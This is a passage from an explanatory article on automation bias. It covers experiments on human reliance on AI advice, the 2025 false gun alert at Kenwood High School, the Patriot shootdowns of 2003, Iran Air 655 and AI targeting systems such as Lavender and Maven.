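An earlier experiment by the same team found no significant increase. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a clock, and those who had worked with the clock kept up the same pace after it disappeared. The pathology experts also worked both with and without a countdown, so a similar carry-over could have hidden an effect of the countdown.

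Results from other studies are mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Rice and colleagues (2008) in which time pressure made people depend more on automation, and work by Rieger and Manzey (2022) in which people relied less on a decision aid when time was short. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then revise their answer. Shortening the time before the first answer did not consistently change reliance on the AI, but shortening the time for revision usually reduced it.

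These results make sense if people under pressure fall back on whatever answer they already have. People who have already answered keep that answer when they have no time to reconsider, while people who see advice before forming a view have only the advice to rely on. Vision AI usually labels an object on the picture as it appears, so the gunner sees the advice before forming a view. Swaroop and colleagues found that time pressure increased reliance on advice in that situation.

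### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement between the studies comes from their different denominators. Holbrook and colleagues' 58.3% is a share of the trials in which the robot disagreed, while the pathologists' 7% is a share of all estimates made with AI. The studies can be compared by the number of correct first answers that people gave up for wrong advice per 100 decisions with advice. By the calculation above, that is about 19 for Holbrook's students and 23 for the online adults. It is 9 for the civilians in the aircraft test, 7 for the pathology experts and 4 for the West Point cadets.

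The gap is smaller on this measure but still large. Some of it reflects how often wrong advice contradicted a correct answer, which happened in about 36 of every 100 trials for Holbrook's students. For most of these experiments, differences in the accuracy of the advice can't explain the rest. The robot's replies, the verdicts on aircraft and the labels in Canberra were each right about half the time, which made them all worthless as evidence, yet people reacted to them very differently.

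The most important factor is probably what people could still see when they decided. In the drone task, the symbols had vanished by then, so looking at the photograph again did not help. In the Canberra clips, the object stayed in view, so the cadets had something other than the label to rely on, although this did not make them accurate.

Uncertainty has a similar effect, and it varies between people doing the same task. The drone operators who yielded to the advice had been less confident than those who didn't, people who scored higher in the aircraft test switched their answers less, and the more confident pathologists relied less on the AI. The Canberra cadets' high confidence may have made them less influenced by labels, whether wrong or correct.

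People also need to see a system fail before they can discount it. Many Canberra cadets noticed an error in the labels, whereas Holbrook's participants knew only that the robot had told them it could make mistakes. A general warning seems to have had little effect without a visible error. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A detector that is right nearly every time could therefore produce more misplaced trust than the Canberra labels did, because the gunner would seldom see it fail.

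Whether people judge before or after seeing advice does not consistently predict how much they rely on it. Swaroop and colleagues found that answering first limited the effect of time pressure. Holbrook's participants also answered first, but they reversed most of the answers that the robot disputed. In the Canberra study, the cadets saw the labels on the film before deciding anything, which should have encouraged reliance, but the researchers detected none. Answering first seems to protect people from wrong advice only if they have a reason to believe their own answer.

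A deadline matters when it gives people less time than they need to check the advice. Swaroop's participants took an average of 86 seconds per puzzle without AI or a timer, so a 60-second target reduced their time to reason. Pathologists routinely make quick visual estimates of tumour cells, so a ten-second limit may have had little effect on them. Some of the Canberra cadets felt no urgency.

A gunner with a sharp picture and several seconds to look is in much the same position as the Canberra cadets. If the person holding the camera steps behind a wall after half a second, the gunner has only a memory of the image and the software's label to go on, as Holbrook's participants did. A soldier who rejects a wrong label in the morning could therefore follow one from the same software at dusk, when the picture is less clear.

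None of the experiments in the table combined trained soldiers, labels that were usually right and a deadline of a few seconds.

| Experiment | Participants and task | Evidence available for checking | Advice | Time limit | Response to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues, experiment 1 | 135 students; enemy or civilian | Symbol gone, memory only | Random, after first answer | 650 ms per photograph, none on the decision | Reversed 58.3% of answers when the robot disagreed, whether it was right or wrong |
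| Holbrook and colleagues, experiment 2 | 423 adults online; same task | Symbol gone, memory only | Random, after first answer | Same | Reversed 67.3% when the robot disagreed, whether it was right or wrong |
| Horowitz and Kahn | About 9,000 adults; friendly or enemy aircraft | Partly hidden aircraft | Random, after first answer | 10 or 7 seconds | Switched in 23% of rounds with advice, right or wrong |
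| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 civilians; same task | Enough visible features in the easier rounds | Random, after first answer | 10 or 7 seconds | Modelled rate of following wrong AI advice: 8.3% of cadets' rounds, 18.2% of civilians' |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts; share of tumour cells | Image visible, but hard to judge | Real detector, two weeks after first estimate | None or 10 seconds | Correct judgement overturned in 7% of estimates, with or without the limit |
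| Swaroop and colleagues, experiment 2 | 316 adults online; logic puzzles | All visible, but slow to check | Best answer 60% of the time, before or after own answer | None or a 60-second target | Matched imperfect advice 41% of the time without clocks and 59% with them (advice first) |
| UNSW Canberra | 81 Australian cadets; shoot or hold fire | Object visible in the clip | Labels wrong about half the time, shown with the object | Clips of about 20 seconds | No detectable effect on decisions |

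## How a false gun alert brought armed police to a school

In the experiments described so far, one person saw the machine's advice and made the decision. On 20 October 2025, a gun alert in Baltimore County, Maryland, passed through a company reviewer, school staff and the police. Officers then pointed guns at teenagers outside Kenwood High School, although three officials had already looked at the alert and cancelled it.

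### From the camera to the police

Taki Allen, then 16, was waiting with three friends for a ride home from football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. A school camera connected to Omnilert's gun detection system recorded him holding something, and the system flagged it as a possible gun.

The school district and the police published a timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and reported in November 2025. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* summarises the complaint that the four students filed on 17 November 2026. No court has ruled on their allegations.

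| Time | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly before 7:04 p.m. | The system flags the object with a 90% confidence rating | Students |
| Seconds later | Omnilert's monitoring team approves the image and forwards it | Omnilert and students |
| 7:04 p.m. | The alert goes out to five people in the school system and ten in the police department | District (time), Inspector General (recipients) |
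| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it | District |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal contacts the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school | District |
| About the same time | She sends him a screenshot from the original alert, and he forwards it to the police | Students |
| 7:21 p.m. | The police dispatch officers | Students |
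| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" | District |

The students allege that at least six police cars came and that officers, many with guns drawn, ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, however, reports that officers detained all four but searched only one. The officers found no gun.

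### Why the company's reviewer approved the image

The Baltimore Banner reports that the Inspector General's investigators traced the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand. They wrote that he was holding an item that "extended slightly beyond the fingers" near his hip or pocket. That fits Allen's account of crumpling the empty bag into his pocket. It was after sunset, and Omnilert blamed the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way he held it.

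The 90% rating is an allegation from the complaint. In *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a civil rights organisation, present it as a 90% probability that there was a gun on campus. That reading assumes that about 90% of alerts with this rating turn out to be guns, which Omnilert could demonstrate only by publishing the actual rate.

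A person then had the chance to catch the mistake. Omnilert spokesperson Blake Mitchell said the monitoring team "verified and forwarded" the image within seconds because it closely resembled someone holding a gun, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. He said most people would still see a gun in it even after learning there wasn't one. Allen, who saw the image when police showed it to him, said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders can't judge which description is right.

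Automation bias could explain the reviewer's error, since the detector had already flagged the object as a suspected weapon. But the reviewer had only seconds to decide and, according to Mitchell, judged an image, while the district's officials also received a short video.

Omnilert's instructions may also help explain the false alert. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the company says it sends anything that could be a firearm for review because missing a real gun is "the worst possible outcome". A reviewer who follows that rule will forward many objects that are probably harmless. In signal detection theory, this reviewer has a low criterion, meaning they need little evidence to forward an image, which is different from trusting the detector too much. Omnilert could tell the two apart by showing the image to other reviewers without the detector's markings or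 score. If most of them also forwarded it, automation bias would be an unlikely explanation.

Human analysts made a similar error in Florida. A detector flagged a clarinet as a gun, the analysts let the alert through, and the school went into lockdown. At Kenwood, a second group of people checked the image and correctly concluded that it showed no gun.

### Why three officials rejected the alert

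According to the complaint, the officials recognised the object as a bag of chips within two minutes. In doing so, they rejected the Omnilert reviewer's approval, as well as the 90% rating if they saw it. They may have discussed the image, so they did not necessarily make three independent judgements.

Their job probably helped, because the district had assigned its safety staff to validate or cancel each alert, so they had to decide what the object was. They also had practice. Lon Engel, one of the students' lawyers, told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. Across the 165 schools that Matthews says use the system, that would be about one per school every two weeks. Central staff who see all the alerts would quickly learn that most are false alarms, while a principal who sees only her own school's alerts would learn this more slowly.

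### How the principal missed the cancellation

The principal received the alert as a text message. She opened the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image, according to the Inspector General's report. Investigators found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. The principal told them she noticed the message only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoken to police, who said officers had already cleared the school grounds.

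According to the Inspector General, she missed the message about the cancellation. Engel instead describes her as overriding it, which would be much more serious because she would have had to know about the cancellation.

The principal may not have known the procedure either. The district had sent her the alert only "for awareness", and administrators with a concern were supposed to contact the central safety staff. A district spokesperson at first said that she had followed protocol by going to the resource officer, then corrected this later in the week. If the spokesperson misunderstood the rule, it was probably not well known in the schools.

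Accounts of the principal's training differ. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a summary of an Ars Technica article, reports that she had received no training on Omnilert. The Baltimore Banner reports that officials told investigators all principals had in-person training before the system went live, but that the district had no attendance logs to prove it. Both accounts can be true if the district offered training that she missed.

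Automation bias explains her decision only in part. UA.News reports that she warned the resource officer in a message that the object "might not" be a weapon, so she was not convinced by the alert. She seems to have wanted someone to check. According to the complaint, she texted the officer "Bwahahaha, thanks for checking" after the search. The text fits that reading, though the students cite the exchange as evidence that the adults laughed about what had happened to them.

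Jovchevski and colleagues would ask whether she had access to evidence against the alert and failed to use it. With her best effort, she could have found the cancellation on her phone, but the way the phone displayed the alert made that harder. She also watched the video, which had been enough for the three officials to rule out a gun. The alert may have made the bag look more like a gun to her, but nobody knows what she would have seen without it.

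### How "might not be a weapon" became "a person with a weapon"

The principal's doubt was lost between her message and the first officer's arrival. The published accounts don't establish who left it out, but this can happen in ordinary ways. People shorten warnings when they pass them on, and "might not" is easy to omit because it doesn't tell the next person what to do. A dispatcher also has to assign the message a call type, and may not have one for an object that a computer flagged and a principal was unsure about.

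Each person can also mistake someone else's caution for a judgement that there is a gun. Suppose an officer looks at the image and puts the chance of a gun at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. He then learns that a company reviewer and a principal both thought the image worth forwarding. If he treats each of their decisions as independent evidence that triples the odds of a gun, the odds become ¼ × 3 × 3 = 9/4, a probability of 69%.

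But if both people forward everything they can't rule out, the officer learns very little from their decisions. Their judgments also aren't independent, because they looked at the same camera footage. His estimate should stay close to 20%.

Knowing about the cancellation would have been far more useful to him. Suppose the safety staff are 20 times as likely to cancel an alert for a harmless object as for a real gun. Their cancellation would then divide the odds of a real gun by 20, to 1 to 80, or about 1%. On these invented figures, an officer who heard only from the people who passed the alert on would put the probability of a gun at 69%, but with the full record it would be about 1%.

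The screenshot made it easy to miss the cancellation. Omnilert's notifications can include an alert's current status, but a screenshot shows only what was on the screen at the time. The cancellation notice went to the people who had received the original alert. If one of them forwards a screenshot, everyone it reaches gets the alert without the correction. According to WMAR, the Inspector General also warned that the district loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved.

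The police department had the correction, however. Ten of the alert's fifteen recipients worked there, and Omnilert says it notified every recipient of the correction. The complaint also identifies one of the three people who cancelled the alert as a police sergeant. Fifteen minutes later, the department sent officers to the school. Engel asks why none of the ten told the officers about the correction.

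### What the officers had to go on

The students allege that the responding officers had the picture but failed to review it before drawing their guns. Len Kamdang of the Lawyers' Committee makes the same claim in Kelleher's *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, saying people "allowed AI to substitute for their judgment".

That criticism may fit the company's reviewer, but it is less convincing for the officers. The report of a person with a weapon had reached them through a principal and a fellow officer. According to the complaint, one officer said after the search that "AI is not the best", but he may have learned where the report came from only after he arrived. If the officers thought a person had seen a gun, they relied too much on a human report.

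The officers also had little time. The first arrived about two minutes after dispatch and could hardly have studied a photograph while driving, but a passenger, or an officer who stopped before approaching the students, could have. The county police said officers responded "appropriately and proportionally" to the information they had.

By then Allen had put the bag away, so the officers couldn't see from his hands that the report was wrong. Nobody at Kenwood fired a shot, but the officers arrived with the same kind of false information that made officers more likely to shoot in Taylor's dispatch experiment. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports that, as the officers left, one thanked the students for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

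### Were 99% of the alerts false?

The complaint cites the Inspector General in stating that more than 99% of Omnilert's alerts in the county's schools were false positives. Matthews explains that the Inspector General's findings were narrower. Omnilert's monitoring removed 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police.

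For every 10,000 objects flagged, Omnilert's staff would remove 9,600 and forward 400, and fewer than four of those would need the police. Alerts that don't need the police can still be useful. Some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, and a school would want to know if a student had a realistic replica.

The true share of false alerts is therefore uncertain but probably high, consistent with the earlier base-rate arithmetic. A school can tolerate many false alerts if someone checks each one before notifying the police. The lawyers allege that school officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts. If so, the officials had good reason to make sure that cancelling an alert would stop the response.

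### The dispute over racial bias

All four students are Black. The Inspector General received claims that the software targeted students of colour and found that it "did not show any bias". According to The Baltimore Banner, this is because the software looks only at a moving object and does not consider a person's race or gender.

That reason does not settle the question, because a detector that takes no account of race can still make more mistakes about some people than others. This could happen if a dark object stands out less against darker skin in poor light. To rule this out, an investigator would have to compare how often the system raises false alerts for Black and White students under similar conditions.

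The finding also covers only the software. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, has asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the students had been White. When WMAR-2 News asked Engel a similar question about the failures of communication, he answered, "Probably not." The earlier experiments on race and weapon errors make the concern reasonable, but they can't show what this principal or these officers would have done.

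### Who is responsible for the response

The students are suing Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. They allege unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence. They want damages and an order barring the county from using Omnilert or similar systems until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts and communicating cancellations. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) quotes their claim that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts".

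In 2025 Omnilert said the system had "operated as designed", and the superintendent at the time also defended it. In November 2026 the company apologised to the students, but it still says the failure came after its own part was over, arguing that the district's staff had cancelled the alert and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

That defence has some force, because the cancellation should have ended the matter. But the Inspector General found that the way the alert appeared on a phone could hide the cancellation, and the messages were part of Omnilert's service. The district bears responsibility too. According to the complaint, it had set the system to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert approved an alert, before the district's own safety staff had made a decision. If administrators and police had received only alerts validated by the safety staff, the principal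 would have had nothing to forward. However, they would then hear about a real gun a minute or two later.

### What the district changed

The Inspector General recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. He also called for training twice a year for executive staff and the county police.

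The district said it would adopt the recommendations. It retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025. It also added reminders about Omnilert to its annual safety training and arranged for resource officers to be reminded of the procedure for alerts after school hours. Administrators with concerns are now to contact the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools directly.

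With a shorter list of recipients, fewer people could forward a cancelled alert, and the app may make cancellations harder to miss. Training should help a principal who doesn't know whom to call, but it would help less when an enlarged picture hides the message.

In Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, the students' lawyers propose changes to police dispatch. They want the dispatch system to log cancellations automatically. They also want dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending officers, and to tell the officers when a call began with an AI alert. At Kenwood, checking the alert's status could have stopped the police response at 7:21 p.m., even after all the earlier mistakes. The retraining and reminders that the district announced in 2025 would not have made the cancellation visible to the dispatcher.

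## Which wrong labels do the most harm where weapons are involved

Nobody fired a shot at Kenwood High School, but in 2003 false reports from the US Army's Patriot missile system led to the deaths of two British airmen and an American pilot within two weeks.

Four things made the Patriot errors dangerous. They led to the use of force that nobody could undo. They were plausible, unlike a "rifle" label on a parked bus, which anyone would see was wrong. The crews had a minute or less to check them. The apparent second check relied on the same information as the first, so it repeated the error.

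### How certain someone should be before firing

How sure the gunner should be before shooting depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the person is a real threat, F the harm of wrongly shooting (a false alarm that someone acts on) and M the harm of wrongly holding fire (a miss). Shooting does needless harm only if the person is not a threat, so its expected harm is (1 − p) × F. Holding fire does harm only if the person is a threat, so its expected harm is p × M. Shooting is the less harmful choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

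p > F ÷ (F + M)

If wrongly shooting is nine times as bad as wrongly holding fire, the gunner needs to be 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 90% certain before shooting. If the two mistakes are equally bad, 50% is enough. In the video game that Correll and colleagues built, wrongly shooting left a player 25 points worse off than holding fire, and wrongly holding fire left a player 50 points worse off than shooting. The scoring therefore favored shooting whenever the player was more than 25 ÷ (25 + 50) = 33% certain.

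The ratio is a moral and legal judgement that the formula can't supply, and rules of engagement partly settle it in advance. The formula also applies to the probability that the person is a threat, which is lower than the probability that the person has a gun.

The threshold also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose wrongly holding fire counts as 1 unit of harm and wrongly shooting as 9, so that shooting requires 90% certainty, and the gunner is 92% certain that the target is an attacker. Shooting now has an expected harm of 0.08 × 9 = 0.72, and never shooting has an expected harm of 0.92. If two more seconds would give the gunner a clear view, and a real attacker would fire first in one case out of ten, waiting has an expected harm of 0.92 × 0.1, or about 0.09. Waiting is by far the best choice, even though the gunner has already passed the threshold for shooting.

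### Why an alert is not enough to justify force

The same formula gives a very different answer when an alert only prompts someone to look at a picture. A wasted look takes a few seconds. If missing a gun is 999 times as bad as a wasted look, an alert is worthwhile whenever the chance of a gun is above 1 ÷ 1,000, or 0.1%. A school may therefore be sensible to set its alert threshold low to catch every gun.

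The harm comes when someone later in the process treats the alert as if it met the standard for force. In the earlier invented example of a camera network, no setting would justify shooting on the alert alone. At the middle setting, about 0.5% of alerts were real. That is five times what a look requires, but further evidence would have to multiply the odds of a gun by about 1,800 to reach the 90% required for force. At the strictest setting, 23% of alerts were real, and further evidence would still have to multiply the odds by 30.

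### Ranking the errors

The table ranks the errors by how much harm a single instance of each is likely to do when an armed person has seconds to act. Nobody has measured this, so the order is a judgement based on the four features above.

| Rank | Error | How it leads to harm | What could catch it in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Friend or civilian called an attacker | The label itself gives a reason to fire | An independent sensor or identification signal |
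| 2 | "Unknown" read as hostile | A lack of information becomes a reason to fire | More time, or a source that can identify the target |
| 3 | Lawful carrying of a weapon taken for hostile intent | A correct "rifle" label seems to settle the matter | The person's behaviour, or knowledge of who carries weapons locally |
| 4 | Harmless object called a weapon | Someone shoots a person who is unarmed | A clear look at the object |
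| 5 | Weapon missed | An attacker acts unopposed | The person's own eyes, if still searching |

The harm from rejecting a correct label depends on what the label was, so this error has no fixed place in a ranking by harm. A gunner who dismisses a correct "camera" label may kill a photographer. Dismissing a correct "rifle" label amounts to missing a weapon.

Calling a harmless object a weapon can be fatal, as when soldiers working without any software mistook journalists' cameras for grenade launchers. This error ranks fourth because people can often catch it when they have a good view of the object. The three officials at Kenwood needed less than two minutes to see that the object was not a gun.

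A good view of the weapon doesn't help when the weapon is real but its owner is no threat. Suppose a detector's "rifle" labels are right 95% of the time, and one in ten armed people in the area is hostile. If unarmed people pose no threat, the chance that someone labelled "rifle" is hostile is 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5%. A perfect detector would raise it only to 10%, so looking harder at the rifle would make the gunner more confident about the label but hardly change the chance that the person is hostile. The Canberra cadets faced this problem because their briefing warned them that local civilians carried weapons.

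A missed weapon ranks last because people are usually no worse off than they would be without the software, as long as they keep looking for weapons themselves. The students in Skitka's study did not always do so. The ranking also assumes that a miss endangers one or two people. Missing a missile heading towards a barracks could be the worst error, which is why the army trained Patriot crews to fire quickly.

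### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

A Patriot battery watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that its radar display had wrongly labeled as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The jet was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The label appeared as the jet began to descend, and showed the missile coming straight at the battery's crew. The battery sent out an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and received no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Both men in the Tornado died instantly.

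The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found many contributing causes:

- Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The inquiry thought that the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.
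- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, which the cockpit may not have displayed.
- All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery did not have those codes loaded.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

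Patriot's software used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for assigning the label. A crew that took the missing reply as confirmation of the label would have counted the same evidence twice.

The missing IFF reply was also weak evidence. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly in the war and in many training exercises. The panel also compared some 41,000 coalition flights with the nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged, and put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at about 4,000 to 1.

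Suppose, for illustration, that one friendly aircraft in 20 fails to answer. A missing reply then multiplies the odds of a missile by 20, from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 200. To be even 50% certain of a missile, a crew would also have needed to see a flight path 200 times as common among missiles as among friendly aircraft. Very broad criteria are unlikely to separate the two that well. The real odds of a missile were probably lower, since the panel's 4,000-to-1 figure counts ballistic missiles, and its summary mentions no attack by a real anti-radiation missile.

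The crew could have avoided the error by waiting, without doing any arithmetic. According to the Ministry of Defence, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had concentrated on generic threats instead of false alarms. Waiting would have seemed much riskier to a crew that believed a missile was seconds from killing them than it does to the gunner in the example above.

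Automation bias is therefore only part of the explanation. The crew relied on a wrong classification, but they had little accessible evidence against it, and the evidence that would have corrected it had not yet arrived. US Central Command blamed the misidentification mainly on the transponder's failure and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed the rules themselves among the causes.

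### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado's loss, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. This precaution failed eleven days later, as Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars*. Hawley, a US Army psychologist, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and later led the army's efforts to make its operators more vigilant.

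By his account, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless someone stops it, so the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, which found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

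The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a different account from Central Command. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and notified a command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery reported a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", and the command centre ordered two launches.

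The accounts disagree on whether anyone meant to fire and on whether the false track came from the jet or from interference. An official summary could have misreported an order to ready the launchers as an order to launch, which would explain the first disagreement but not the second. The Defense Science Board warned that investigators often had too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

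The missile report was false in both accounts, and Central Command's version shows how agreement among reports can make such an error more dangerous. If the odds of a missile again start at 1 in 4,000 and each report justifies multiplying them by 100, three independent reports would raise them to 250 to 1, a probability above 99%. If all three came from one cause, such as interference or a track that the stations had shared, they would count as a single report. The odds would then be only 1 to 40, or about 2%, although the operators' screens would look the same.

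Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused damage or deaths. Hawley counts eleven engagements, two of which hit friendly aircraft, so about 82% were correct. That is less than the 90% that a nine-to-one ratio of harms would require. Two errors would seem negligible among 41,000 friendly flights, so how safe Patriot looks depends on whether its errors are measured against those flights or against the number of times it fired.

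After the second shootdown, the US Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. A ban like this prevents deaths from false alarms, but it also stops crews from firing at almost all real missiles. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody died because of the rule.

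In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg misidentified an F/A-18 from its own carrier group and shot it down over the Red Sea. Janes reports that both aviators ejected safely. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, investigators found that some IFF displays had been out of date or missing. The sailors on watch did not clearly understand which identification functions were working, so they could not have known what a missing reply meant.

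### Iran Air 655 and the assumption of hostility

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing nearly 300 people. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civilian and military aircraft, and headed towards the ship. The captain had less than five minutes to decide what to do.

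The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He says the aircraft was first designated "unidentified assumed hostile" on the ship. A crew member then detected a military transponder code that US intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced an F-14. One officer suggested it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the ship's combat centre questioned the F-14 label.

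The airliner was not transmitting the military code. Crowe's review suggests that the equipment may have picked it up from another aircraft. The operator had pointed the equipment at the area around the airfield, and it did not automatically follow the airliner away.

Crowe did not think the F-14 label made much difference. Without it, he wrote, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. If he was right, the assumption that the aircraft was hostile would have been enough to lead the crew to shoot down an airliner, even without a wrong label, unless something showed within minutes that it was harmless.

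Much of the other evidence against the airliner fitted a civilian flight just as well. The plane had left late, was flying towards the ship, and was three or four miles from the centre of a 20-mile-wide air corridor. It did not answer radio warnings, but the U.S. Naval Institute notes that only one was clear enough that the pilot could not have thought it was for another aircraft, and a different US ship sent that one 40 seconds before the launch. Silence is good evidence of hostility only if an innocent pilot would have heard the warning, understood that it was for him and had time to answer.

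The US Navy continued to teach a version of this assumption. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* quotes a 1991 training manual that warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and advised sending aircraft to investigate. But if time was short and no correct reply came, the Navy taught sailors that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The less time a crew has to identify an unknown aircraft, the more likely this rule is to make them label it hostile. The rule may still be right for a ship that faces frequent attacks and few airliners, but civilian air corridors covered more than half of the Gulf in 1988.

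### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

Crowe's review does not support the earlier claim by Kahn and colleagues that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified an airliner. According to the review, Aegis collected accurate data, but nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. Identifying the type was "still a matter for human judgment". The review also states that the sensors did not clearly rule out an F-14.

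Kahn and colleagues explain that Aegis can automatically assign a track a category such as "friend", "unknown" or "hostile". That is different from recognising an airliner, and Crowe reports a hostile category for this aircraft.

The measurements, however, fit an airliner better. In the last minute before the launch, an officer began reporting that the aircraft was losing altitude, when it was climbing and had passed 13,000 feet. Three others on watch supported him, perhaps because they had heard him say it. The investigators could not reconcile these reports with the recorded data. The Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that the crew also misread the speed and bearing data.

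The mistaken view of the aircraft persisted well after the launch. In the first official account, Crowe described it as diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside the air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation later found that it had been climbing inside the corridor at 400 to 475 miles an hour.

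The airliner's transponder was also sending a commercial flight's code, according to the Naval Institute. In his review, Crowe confirms that the ship received the type of signal civilian aircraft use, but adds that an attacker could have sent one as a disguise.

Crowe's judgement that the crew's mistakes changed nothing deserves some caution. He had given the inaccurate first account, and in his review he cleared the captain and mostly blamed Iran. His statement about what Aegis could identify is more reliable because it concerns the system's design rather than anyone's conduct.

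The crew therefore misread correct data, but no one has shown that they rejected a correct label, so the Vincennes case is weak evidence of algorithm aversion. If the stray code did come from another aircraft, the crew also trusted one machine reading too much. Advice to trust the equipment more would then have helped with the altitude but made the F-14 error worse.

### Lavender, Gospel and Maven

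Official inquiries reconstructed what the Patriot and Vincennes crews saw, sometimes to the second. Much less is public about the AI systems that help choose ground targets. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues report that the Israeli military has used two such systems, Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants.

A wrong recommendation from such a system could be the highest-ranked type of error, labeling a civilian as an enemy. An analyst can see that a camera is not a rifle, but may have no photograph or sensor data that shows whether a man belongs to an armed group. If the analyst can check a name only by going back to the records that produced it, the check may repeat the mistake.

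How long analysts spent on each name is disputed. Kahn and colleagues believe that rushed reviews mattered less than the confidence level commanders accepted, but errors are no less likely if they are right. A commander who accepts a confidence level sets the certainty threshold in the formula above for every name on the list. If a list holds 1,000 names and each has a 90% chance of being right, about 100 are wrong.

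The nine-to-one ratio behind a 90% threshold is also based only on the person on the list. A strike on a home may kill relatives and neighbours too, which makes a wrong strike more harmful and means even a correct one can kill civilians. An analyst working through a list also seldom faces the urgency of the Patriot crew, who thought a missile was about to hit them. The target may move, but the analyst can often take another hour without anyone dying, so there is less excuse for acting on a doubtful label.

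Before 2026, according to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq War. If the two groups handled similar numbers of targets, each person in the newer one handled about 100 times as many. The comparison doesn't show how much less checking each target received, because it doesn't say how many of the original 2,000 checked targets and how many collected and passed on information.

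Kahn and colleagues, citing press reports, say that Maven helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short time during the 2026 war against Iran. They don't give an error rate or say how long anyone reviewed a target, and they attribute no mistaken strike to the system. US forces could have reached that speed by getting information sooner and still reviewing it carefully, or by hardly reviewing it at all.

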